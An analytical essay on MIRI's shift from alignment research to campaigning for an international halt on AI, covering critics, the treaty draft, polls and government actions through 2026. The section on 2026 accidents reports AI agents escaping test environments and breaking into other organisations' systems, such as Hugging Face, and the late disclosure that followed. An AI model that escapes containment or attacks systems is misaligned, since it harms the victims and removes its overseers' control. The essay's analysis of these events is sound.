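Katja Grace published her case against this pessimism through AI Impacts on 22 December 2022, three weeks after the release of ChatGPT and well before the public reaction that surprised MIRI. She had been arguing with colleagues about it for months. She caricatured their position as a conversation in which some people propose to prevent disaster by designing a godlike AI of perfect goodness. They admit this is ambitious but say they are extremely smart. After a decade and a half, they give up. When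 somebody then suggests trying to stop the dangerous AI, they reply that this would mean coordinating many people and that they aren't delusional.

Her main complaint was that people responded with enormous efforts when alignment looked enormously difficult, but stopped thinking about politics when it looked difficult, which she saw as a double standard. She had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI research, but she thought the first guess should be "probably" and that people should think about it a decent amount before ruling it out.

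Grace also thought that people treated any temporary delay as no delay at all. Yudkowsky's argument about the spread of AI encourages that habit, since it is mostly about how somebody eventually catches up. But ten extra years would matter a great deal to anyone trying to solve alignment.

She listed valuable technologies that people had held back out of caution. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or genetic enhancement, even though these could make them more competitive, and they have held back without needing an explicit agreement.

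These examples count against the idea that nobody can resist a profitable technology. They are weaker evidence against MIRI's own argument, which requires that nobody build a superintelligence. A scientist in China did edit the genes of human babies, and the authorities imprisoned him afterwards. In MIRI's view, it would be too late to respond once someone had built a superintelligence.

A LessWrong commenter later made the charge more bluntly, writing that for ten years the people most afraid of dangerous AI had responded by researching how to build AI, and had looked down on the obvious step of asking governments to make it illegal. The commenter admitted to having done such research too. Others replied that the aim had been to build *friendly* AI, and that no one could reasonably have expected politicians to care before ChatGPT. The commenter also asked what exactly governments should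 do if 40% of the public became as frightened as the researchers were. That question was harder to dismiss, and hardly anyone on the forum was working on it.

MIRI had evidence about how governments handled other dangers, but none about how they would respond to a serious request to stop AI. Suppose one person thinks each serious campaign has a 30% chance of winning real restraint and another thinks 1% (both numbers are invented). If ten independent campaigns failed, the optimist should have serious doubts, because ten failures would have only a 3% chance on the optimist's view (0.7¹⁰) and a 90% chance on the pessimist's (0.99¹⁰). If nobody campaigns, the lack of success fits both views equally well.

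MIRI also made itself less able to find out whether its pessimism was right. Around the beginning of 2013 it sold the Singularity Summit, its annual public conference, and decided to do less outreach and concentrate on mathematics. The organiser of the volunteers who built AI Safety Info, a website that answers questions about AI risk, wrote in the 2023 discussion that the movement's thinkers had "very little faith" in wider public debate and sometimes discouraged people from trying to reach the public. According to another reader, Yudkowsky still thought in early 2023 that people who wanted to work on AI policy were hopelessly naive and should first try to ban gain-of-function research. Advice like that can make a pessimistic forecast come true, because the people who follow it never find out whether they would have succeeded.

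Some of the caution came from LessWrong's culture. A commenter on *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* argued that the forum's norms "essentially forbid" politically effective speech because they require people to state inconvenient truths regardless of the social consequences. MIRI's later campaign is evidence against this argument, since it has been blunt and has still found an audience.

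MIRI made its views public and had some contact with government. Yudkowsky discussed the danger on Sam Harris's popular podcast, and MIRI advised the White House in 2016. Other organisations, including policy institutes with more political experience, could also have asked for a halt, but they asked for little. MIRI's influence might explain some of their caution, but they also had their own reasons, such as the fear of locking in bad rules.

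One person who had been pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021 later said that the main obstacle had been the lack of any policy that seemed likely to help. They still thought this was a fair objection to seeking power first and deciding what to do with it later. But they had been wrong to expect that no development in AI would alarm people enough to change politics. They decided to trust Yudkowsky's rhetoric less where he had not clearly explained his reasoning.

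Only a narrow version of the charge of neglect is therefore true. MIRI thought about politics and occasionally took part in it, but before 2023 it did not try what it now considers most important.

### Is MIRI making the same mistake twice?

Dai objected in a comment on MIRI's January 2024 strategy update. He had argued in 2011 and at other times that MIRI was overconfident about how quickly it could solve both AI and alignment. He wrote that it was probably overconfident again, this time about how hard alignment is. He doubted that anybody could be so certain this far ahead.

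He set out the older half of the charge in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). He writes that around 2013 MIRI planned to build a "world-altering Friendly AI", and that people could have seen even then that the plan was bad. A small team could not be sure that it had found every hidden way its AI could go wrong. A careful team would therefore never dare to switch the AI on, which would make the plan pointless, and a team that switched it on anyway would be reckless. Success would also have given a few people enormous power that most of the world would not have trusted them with.

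Dai thinks the plan did lasting harm by encouraging others to join the race and by drawing attention away from calls for a pause. Shane Legg first came across the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Legg co-founded DeepMind ten years later, after Yudkowsky had introduced him to the investor Peter Thiel. If Dai is right, MIRI's early choices helped create one of the companies it now wants governments to stop.

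Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who described his reply as partly devil's advocacy, answered that Dai was conflating two decisions. Yudkowsky's talks and introductions may have helped DeepMind, but he could have done both without planning to build anything. Dai himself had urged MIRI in 2004 to put more resources into publicising the danger, which could also have drawn attention to AGI. Byrnes understood MIRI to have been saying that its plan was very bad but every other plan was worse. If that was MIRI's position, Dai has to show that another plan would have worked better.

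People also disagree about what the plan was. In a video posted in 2011, Yudkowsky said that somebody had to build a Friendly AI and that his institute was that somebody. But a commenter who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade remembered the strategy as making technical progress, building up a public research field and helping important decision-makers think more clearly. Another recalled that around 2016 MIRI deliberately gave up the idea of an AI that would run the future and aimed for a limited one that could stabilise the world, though the commenter was unsure of the date.

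The evidence of overconfidence is less clear than Dai suggests. Yudkowsky had said that other approaches, such as making people more intelligent, might turn out to be better. One researcher in the discussion called his rejection of that approach "fairly tepid". MIRI still put most of its effort into research that it later judged to have failed.

Another complaint is that MIRI kept its conclusions even though the way people build AI had changed completely. Clara Collier, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book for *Asterisk* magazine, observed that Yudkowsky had once expected little from neural networks, and that MIRI's argument had hardly changed now that they dominate the field. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum claimed to remember that in about 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky still preferred an older approach based on hand-written symbols and rules. The critic later checked the old exchanges,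 admitted misremembering important details and asked readers to treat the account as unreliable.

In reply to Collier's point, a MIRI employee, giving a personal view, said that the argument had never depended on the method. The employee argued that a powerful AI would be hard to align even if people understood every part of it, and that they understand neural networks much less well. The employee compared Yudkowsky to a spectator who watches a person play a strong chess program and can't predict the moves but knows which side will win. This shows that the argument is consistent but doesn't establish that it is correct, because people have watched chess programs win many times and have never watched anyone try to align a superintelligence.

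Outside critics point to the same weakness. Kraus (2025) reviews the book for the legal publication Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and considers its case unproven. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that nobody can test such predictions. They have an interest in the outcome, since they work at the AI company Mechanize and wrote the essay to answer people who say their work will destroy the world.

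Dai's criticism weakens MIRI's certainty much more than it weakens the case for a halt. He put the chance of losing most of the future's value through failed alignment at about 50%. He also thought there was about a 50% chance of losing it even if alignment succeeded, for example because people used their new power foolishly. Together these figures imply about a 75% chance of losing it (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). He considered this more than enough to justify something like a pause.

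He worried that if MIRI stakes its campaign on alignment being nearly impossible and turns out to be wrong, everyone who calls for a pause could lose credibility, including those who gave other reasons. A MIRI employee answered that the campaign does not need that claim. Officials can easily check that alignment is unsolved, that experts do not agree on a solution, and that many leaders in the field fear they won't find one in time. It is much harder to convince officials that a solution is generations away.

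MIRI would be wise to rely on the claims officials can check. The employee was less willing to adopt Dai's broader message, because warning governments that bad people might misuse a superintelligence could encourage those governments to build one first.

### Did the turn to policy cost alignment its researchers?

Lisa Thiergart, whose dissent appears in a footnote to the strategy update, agreed that MIRI could help with policy in the short term. But she wanted it to hire more people for experimental research and to use its mathematical work to develop theory that could support safety standards. She thought government scientists and company leaders most needed technical arguments for the danger, preferably backed by experiments, and that MIRI might be unusually able to supply them. MIRI planned to rely more on philosophical arguments addressed to the public.

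In 2024 MIRI parted with its agent foundations team, which had continued the mathematical research that was MIRI's main effort from 2013. The leaders had considered changing the team's focus, or keeping it as an independent group with its own funding under MIRI's legal sponsorship, but decided on a complete separation. An employee explained that there was not enough shared hope in the research for MIRI to keep supporting it, though the employee was personally glad it existed. MIRI still paid for some other alignment work.

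The decision puzzled people who had taken MIRI's argument for a halt seriously. One asked why an organisation that wanted to buy time would stop supporting researchers who might use it. Another drafted an open letter against the decision, but after talking to the team concluded that the team would be healthier at an organisation that believed in its work. No such organisation was ready to take the team in. A small group applied for money on behalf of several former members and received relatively little, and at last report the researchers were still mostly applying for funding separately.

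This was a real loss, since it deprived MIRI's mathematicians of an employer and a reliable source of money. As far as the public record shows, they did not leave to write treaties, which is what opponents of policy careers had feared.

MIRI's justification is that research will probably not finish in time unless policy delays AI. In the discussion of the team's departure, a critic pointed out that a delay is useless if nobody makes progress during it, and suggested maximising the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of new insights. MIRI's researchers gave a median of nine years until AGI. If policy work created a 3% chance of stretching this to thirty years (both numbers are invented), the average time available would rise from 9 years to 9.63 (0.97 × 9 + 0.03 × 30), or by 7%. On the critic's measure, the policy work would then be worthwhile only if it slowed research by less than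 about 6.5%.

But averages are misleading if alignment needs a minimum amount of work. Suppose it would take today's researchers thirty years. In nine years, even twice as many researchers would do only eighteen years' worth of that work, and everyone would still die. Only the 3% of cases with a halt offer any hope, so it makes sense to work on policy even if research suffers considerably. Someone who thinks alignment could take five years should protect research instead. MIRI's choice depends heavily on its estimate of how hard alignment is, which Dai distrusts.

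The halt also needs people to carry on the research while it lasts. If MIRI's pessimism drives them away, governments could secure a treaty but have too few researchers to use the time it provides. One reader of the strategy update wrote that MIRI's apparent surrender had demoralised many young people who might have worked on the problem. Another also found it demoralising but kept working, and did not blame MIRI for being honest. MIRI can't reasonably hide its view to keep up morale, but it could fund more research by people who disagree with it.

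*The current bottleneck is political will* argues the opposite, that the field already has more policy ideas than it can get governments to adopt. The essay describes the stages each policymaker has to pass through before acting, and says that advocates neglect even basic good practice in moving policymakers through them. That work needs patient lobbyists more than mathematicians, so if the essay is right, the two kinds of work compete mainly for money, and more money for both would largely settle the argument.

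### Whose work does the treaty rest on?

MIRI's treaty depends on technical policy research, much of which other people did. Scher and colleagues cite three studies on how to find chips and check their use. Scher and Thiergart wrote one of them at MIRI in 2024, and it is close to the kind of work Thiergart had asked for in her dissent. The other two come largely from researchers elsewhere, although Scher was one of many co-authors on the one that Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative published. Miles Brundage, whose 2017 careers guide urged people to go into AI policy, helped write both.

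They cite reports from two American policy institutes, the Center for a New American Security and RAND, for the claim that inspectors will at first need physical access to chips. On limiting the number of operations used in training, they refer readers to work by Lennart Heim, a specialist in AI and computing power, and others. Heim is an author of seven works in their reference list.

This is good evidence that MIRI needed people who knew about chips, inspections and law, and that it was useful for somebody to train them before governments became interested. MIRI was able to draft its treaty within three years of changing its strategy partly because others had followed Brundage's early advice to put research before advocacy.

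The reference list is much weaker evidence for the value of what the early policy researchers wrote. All its studies of chips and verification date from 2024 or 2025, after MIRI had changed course. The only cited work on AI governance from the years of the governance turn is a 2016 mathematical model of an arms race. The treaty also borrows heavily from nuclear and chemical weapons agreements that are older than the field. Readers also can't tell from the list how many of these studies other people would have written anyway. American export controls gave governments their own reason to pay for research on chips, and the RAND report is about exempting some chips from those controls.

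Citing a method doesn't show that it would work or that its inventors want a halt. The cited studies describe tools that governments could also use to enforce much weaker rules. Brundage has proposed a joint international project to develop AI, one of the alternatives that Scher and colleagues reject.

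## What have events since 2024 shown about coordination?

By December 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, the heads of leading AI companies had called for a slowdown, and the American government had forced one company to withdraw its best models. But the United States and China had not agreed to limit AI development. MIRI had underestimated how alarmed people would become, though events have not yet shown that it was wrong about treaties.

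Coordination can be divided into four levels, each more demanding than the last. The first is paying attention to a danger, which takes almost no effort. The second is a voluntary promise, which costs a company some money and limits its freedom, though the company can later break it. The third is national law, which lets a state compel companies under its jurisdiction but gives it much less power over its rivals. The fourth is a binding agreement between states, which can restrain rivals too. A halt needs an agreement that includes both the United States and China. In its communications strategy, MIRI expected attention to lead to action, writing that "the more the general public calls for regulation, the more likely that regulation becomes".

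### What did MIRI's campaigns achieve?

MIRI's biggest effort was Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which came out in September 2025 and reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list. Interviews with the two drew millions of views. An unusually wide range of people endorsed the book, including a retired three-star general, the economist Ben Bernanke and the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Journalists either hailed it or dismissed it. Asterisk's critical review, *More Was Possible*, observed that roughly the first two-thirds of the book told a story that had circulated on blogs and mailing lists mostly between 2005 and 2008.

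MIRI wrote at the end of 2025 that it was too early to assess the book's impact confidently. Several members of Congress had told its staff that it had influenced their thinking, but MIRI added that "it remains to be seen how much this translates into action". A Canadian House of Commons committee invited Bourgon to testify, and Scher spoke about verification to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers. Few groups of MIRI's size get such invitations, but none of these officials had committed their governments to anything.

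In December 2025 MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. It raised $3.4 million, 57% of the target, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, added $1.6 million in matching money. More than half of the donors had not given to MIRI before. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Together, the donations roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. They pay for several more years of campaigning, but they mostly show the confidence of a few rich people.

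MIRI tried several ways of reaching the public in 2026. It started AI StopWatch, a daily news service that also covers jobs and privacy, hoping to reach people who do not already worry about extinction. It published an article in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, asking the American government to lead efforts towards a global halt. It also promoted *The AI Doc*, a documentary that sold around 80,000 cinema tickets in its first ten days. Two MIRI staff were interviewed for the film, but MIRI had no other part in making it.

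In November MIRI launched an advertising campaign, donotaccept.ai, and planned to show its video in cinemas and put up outdoor advertisements in New York. In a LessWrong post, *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) doubted that the campaign would persuade anyone new. The video warns that superintelligence threatens everything people love but doesn't define superintelligence or explain the threat. Viewers might also confuse the word with "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI in general. One reader replied that many people respond better to an emotional appeal if the arguments come later. Another thought that any advertising was better than none, because its absence suggests that few people care. Nobody in the discussion had figures on how viewers responded.

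There is little data on whether any of this changed minds. MIRI reports that a survey taken before and after a talk by Soares at Harvard showed an effect on the audience's opinions, but people who attend such a talk are not typical voters. A reader of the 2025 fundraising appeal asked which of MIRI's past projects had succeeded and how it could tell. An employee, giving a personal opinion, called the book a "slam dunk", but said MIRI preferred to try many unusual things without justifying each one exhaustively. That may be a sensible way to choose projects, but it leaves outsiders to judge the results mainly by sales and view counts. MIRI did say it wanted to hire someone to measure which arguments work.

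### Alarm from other sources

Much of the alarm in 2026 came from inside the AI companies. On 9 September Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His post had 169 million views when Osterhout (2026) wrote about it in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* less than a week later. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon that he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%. MIRI deserves some credit for developing and spreading the argument over two decades. But the story was newsworthy because people who built these systems believed the argument, which MIRI could not have brought about through advertising.

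Opinion polls in the autumn of 2026 found widespread worry about AI. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said it was developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) cites that result and compares five surveys, all of which found more negative than positive views.

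These polls measure different things. A person can think AI is developing too fast because of jobs or electricity bills, without worrying about extinction. Quinnipiac did ask about survival, but its 73% includes people who were only somewhat concerned. Neither poll measured how many voters would give up better medicines or a lead over China for a worldwide halt. The polls are still strong evidence against one part of MIRI's old pessimism, the expectation that people would stay calm because they saw no one around them alarmed.

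MIRI particularly wanted to persuade people with national security experience, and many of them are worried too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of American specialists, including former under secretaries and retired generals or admirals. Most respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in exchange for global leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict controls on AI, supported the survey, and people who choose to answer 70 questions about AI may care more about it than their colleagues. But the result suggests that American officials might be more open to restraint than their government's public position implies.

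In the United States, Leading the Future launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to discourage politicians from regulating AI. Less than three weeks before the November 2026 elections, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the group had received no new donations in the previous quarter and that rival groups favouring AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. This fits MIRI's expectation that politicians will follow the public. But candidates can offer voters tougher rules on chatbots or audits without bringing a halt any closer, and they have good reason to offer these easier measures first.

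### What have companies promised?

In June 2026 Anthropic argued in a blog post that people would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop frontier AI development. This is close to MIRI's off switch, although MIRI wants governments to use it for as long as necessary. MIRI thought the statement important enough to ask its supporters to contact their representatives about a halt.

The calls became stronger in September. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the United Nations Security Council that a risk of catastrophe was not "remotely acceptable", whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. *A.I. policy paralysis at a time of A.I. panic* (Bryant, 2026) describes both statements as part of a month of doomsday warnings. MIRI reports that more than a thousand AI company employees also called for a potential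 industry slowdown. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed the new commitments in the leaders' statements.

These statements are evidence that the companies have a coordination problem. A company that thinks the race is too fast but fears losing it would want rules that bind everybody, and Anthropic and OpenAI told the British Parliament in October that voluntary pledges were not enough. However, it is easier to ask for a strict law that does not yet exist than to accept outside criticism now, and Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's call for binding AI rules marks a threshold*, also notes a Reuters report that both companies had sought control over what their outside evaluators could publish.

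Anthropic then made a larger concession. It gave six researchers from METR the kind of access its own employees have, and it can't veto what they publish (Linford 2026, *Anthropic's no-veto testers signal a shift in AI oversight*). This could make a later slowdown easier to verify, but it doesn't slow anything down by itself.

The American government set deadlines for some of the companies' promises. On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later, so the companies might have to choose auditors before knowing exactly what standards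 to meet.

In early December it was not yet clear whether the companies would meet these deadlines. The accord goes further than the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023, because it requires companies to spend money and let in outside auditors. It also includes Meta and SpaceX, not just the companies that talk most about safety. But a company can keep training larger models while the auditors work there, since none of these tasks requires it to stop.

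The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration of 9 November, includes foreign governments but is even less demanding. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that the document set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Without the two countries that do most frontier development, the declaration could at best establish habits that a later agreement might build on.

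### What can one government force companies to do?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which legally restrict what foreigners may obtain, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order issued the same month had described a "voluntary framework" for giving the government early access to top models and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) nevertheless called the result a licensing system in practice.

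This weakens the old view that governments are too slow and confused to restrain AI companies. Officials acted against one of the strongest companies in the field without a new law, a treaty or years of preparation. But a company ordered to withdraw a model from customers can still train the next one, and MIRI fears that someone will build a superintelligence, whether or not anyone sells it. MIRI's draft treaty would control the training itself.

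The US government used a similar power against China in November. Chinese companies had been renting time on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, so they could get computing power without importing the chips. The United States now requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

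If Moonshot is right, officials can slow a frontier developer by controlling its chips, even when the chips are in someone else's data center. MIRI's treaty depends on the same idea. Officials enforcing the November rule will also need to know who uses large clusters remotely, as would treaty inspectors.

The motive makes the rule a poor model for a treaty, though. The rule slows Chinese companies while American ones continue, which Beijing suspects is what Americans want when they talk about restraint. It also gives China another reason to make its own chips, and a separate Chinese supply chain would make a future halt harder to verify. Imposing limits on a rival also doesn't show that the American government would accept the same limits on itself.

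The US government has not always coordinated well with its allies either. It had asked American companies to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, but dropped the request in October, according to Linford (2026) in *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen*. Britain is a close ally, and the institute only wanted to test the models. An agreement with China would go further, requiring both governments to open their most valuable laboratories to officials from a rival.

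The European Union is unusual because its AI Act binds 27 countries. European governments have shown that states can pass binding rules on AI together, though these states already shared courts and a market. By mid-October the European Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and Reuters reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. The Commission can fine companies and restrict their access to the European market, but it cannot stop a company from training a model in Texas or Shanghai if the company is willing to lose European customers.

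### Are governments negotiating a treaty?

By early December 2026, no government had publicly announced negotiations on a treaty to halt or cap frontier AI, though several politicians had asked for one. Senator Bernie Sanders held an online forum on the subject in April and compared the task to Cold War agreements on nuclear weapons. He also said that "there has been no serious discussion about this existential threat". In January, Representative Brad Sherman had held up a copy of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Congress. Individual legislators can call for a treaty, but in the United States the president has to negotiate it.

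The issue received much more attention when world leaders met at the United Nations in September. Aguirre (2026) describes the week in *Statement*. An international scientific panel warned that safeguards on AI were "unravelling", and Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

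Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the speeches but wanted countries to act immediately under their own laws. He asked them to license AI companies, hold executives criminally liable for significant harm and stop the development of the most dangerous abilities, especially AI that improves itself. He also wanted them to close their markets to companies that could not meet basic safety requirements. Many of these measures do not need a treaty, so a few countries with large markets could start without waiting for the US government. The measures would have less effect on a developer that did not need those markets or had government backing.

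On 23 November Guterres went further and asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). He cannot make countries negotiate, and his term ends in December 2026, so someone else will have to keep pressing them. A framework could also take many forms short of a halt, such as shared accident reports.

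At a New York forum in September, ministers and UN officials called on states to start negotiating a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons in November. The agreement would cover machines that choose and attack targets, not the training of general-purpose models. If states reached such an agreement, MIRI could cite it as evidence that governments can give up some military uses of AI, but it would not limit how capable AI became.

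The most important talks are between the United States and China. In May, a headline in the newsletter X-Risk Daily (2026) described an American proposal for a dialogue on AI safety as the main substantive result of Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping. The two governments later agreed to hold talks. MIRI's staged plan starts with contacts like these, but neither government has agreed to slow AI development.

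### Did the accidents of 2026 change politics?

Soares predicted in 2022 that an AI accident short of a catastrophe would probably not lead governments to respond adequately. In mid-2026, AI agents at leading companies got out of test environments, and some broke into other organisations' systems. These incidents are the best test of his prediction so far, although they caused far less harm than a pandemic.

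People who studied the incidents disagreed about how alarming they were. Ajeya Cotra took part in the independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, into the attack on Hugging Face. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she gives her personal view that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get. She admits that before the investigation she had badly misunderstood what had happened, including its scale. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) argues that the agents were not hacking in the ordinary sense, that OpenAI had failed to restrict them properly, and that journalists had accepted the industry's dramatic story about its own products. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports similar criticism that many of the year's incidents resulted from companies' poor security.

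Even if Higgins is right about the security, the incidents are not reassuring. Companies with excellent engineers and strong reasons to avoid embarrassment still failed to contain their agents, and more capable agents will be better at finding security mistakes. But the dispute gave people who wanted to do little a respectable reason for it, since bad security calls for better security rather than a halt. Yudkowsky described a similar problem in his argument about fire alarms, in which people fail to act because there is no signal that everyone accepts.

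The incidents did persuade some sceptics. The economist Joshua Gans had argued that theoretical scenarios did not justify slowing AI and that people should wait for evidence of harm. In *It's worse* (Gans, 2026), he accepted that the evidence had arrived, much faster than he had imagined, but he thought there were no good options for dealing with it. Someone can therefore take a warning shot very seriously without supporting a treaty.

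The American government responded mainly by gathering information. Its new Super Intelligence Force first met in October. Hashim and Irwin report that the force commissioned a study of AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It also assigned Emil Michael, an administration official, to set up an incident reporting system. Together with the audits under the White House accord, these steps could help officials learn of the next accident sooner. The table compares what happened with what people expected in the 2022 debate over Soares's argument.

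| Expectation in 2022 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Soares: governments will not respond adequately | No government has capped or halted frontier training |
| Hubinger and Shah: companies will become more careful | Some companies let outside evaluators in and ask for binding rules, but all the leading ones keep building stronger models |
| A reader of Soares's post: a worried government might race harder | Trump has rejected international governance, and Washington has tightened chip rules against China |

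Soares has been right about the result so far. The incidents fall short of the LessWrong definition of a convincing warning shot, which is one that leads more than half of policymakers to want to stop AI development. His critics can fairly say that governments and companies did more than ignore the problem, and that Hubinger and Shah had hoped mainly for changes inside companies. It is hard to know how much the incidents contributed to the September accord, because Coxon's resignation and the companies' own appeals came in between. The June order against Anthropic came before the July break-ins, so it cannot have been a response to them.

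Four months is also too short for a strong conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in July somebody saw an even chance that governments would eventually respond with a halt. Seeing no halt by December was certain if they never would, and still perhaps 95% likely if they eventually would, because treaties take time. Seeing no halt should then raise the probability that they never will only from 50% to about 51% (1 ÷ 1.95).

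The absence of smaller agreements is more discouraging. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments took five months to agree on a convention requiring countries to notify one another of nuclear accidents. The convention didn't require them to give up any reactors, so it was much easier to accept than a halt. A comparable treaty on AI incidents would have been a modest request in 2026. The Paris Call's promise of shared alerts has a similar purpose, but it is voluntary and the two most important countries did not join.

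The incidents also tested MIRI's new strategy. Bourgon had argued in 2024 that policy work might succeed later, after a disaster had made officials more receptive. MIRI published its draft treaty in November 2025, eight months before the break-ins, so a detailed proposal was ready for any government that wanted a halt. Officials instead chose audits, testing and incident reports, which other policy researchers had been recommending for years. This supports Bourgon's advice to prepare before a crisis, but it suggests that frightened governments will choose the least demanding of the prepared policies. MIRI can answer that officials need more than eight months to become familiar with a draft, and that a worse accident would make the milder measures look inadequate.

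MIRI's own assessment, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), appeared on 16 September, a year after the book. It covers the book's success and how quickly AI had advanced, and stresses how late the public learned of the incidents. By its account, agents started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, the company did not give even a partial explanation until the end of July, and investigators showed in August that things had been much worse than the first announcements implied. Such delays are a serious problem for anyone who relies on warning shots, because a government cannot respond to an accident that a company has not disclosed. They also make Washington's reporting system more useful than it might seem to someone who wants an immediate halt.

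In another autumn update, MIRI wrote that the global conversation on AI "has begun". That fairly describes what changed between 2024 and 2026, though it is a modest result for an organisation that wants a worldwide halt. MIRI can cite the polls and the September speeches as evidence that persuasion works, but its critics can argue that the same months show even persuaded governments prefer audits at home and restrictions on their rivals.

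Some people who want a pause already think waiting for governments is too slow. In the TIME article *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti, who campaigns for a ban, argued that governments should prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (Miotti, 2026). In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) advises most non-technical people working on AI safety to press the companies directly or lobby the state of California. He recommends lobbying the federal government for a pause only if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack occurs within six months. An international treaty is not among his main recommendations for them. He thinks there may be an even chance of superintelligence by early 2028 without a slowdown. If countries took the full year that Guterres proposed, they would finish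 their framework in November 2027 and would still have to put it into effect.
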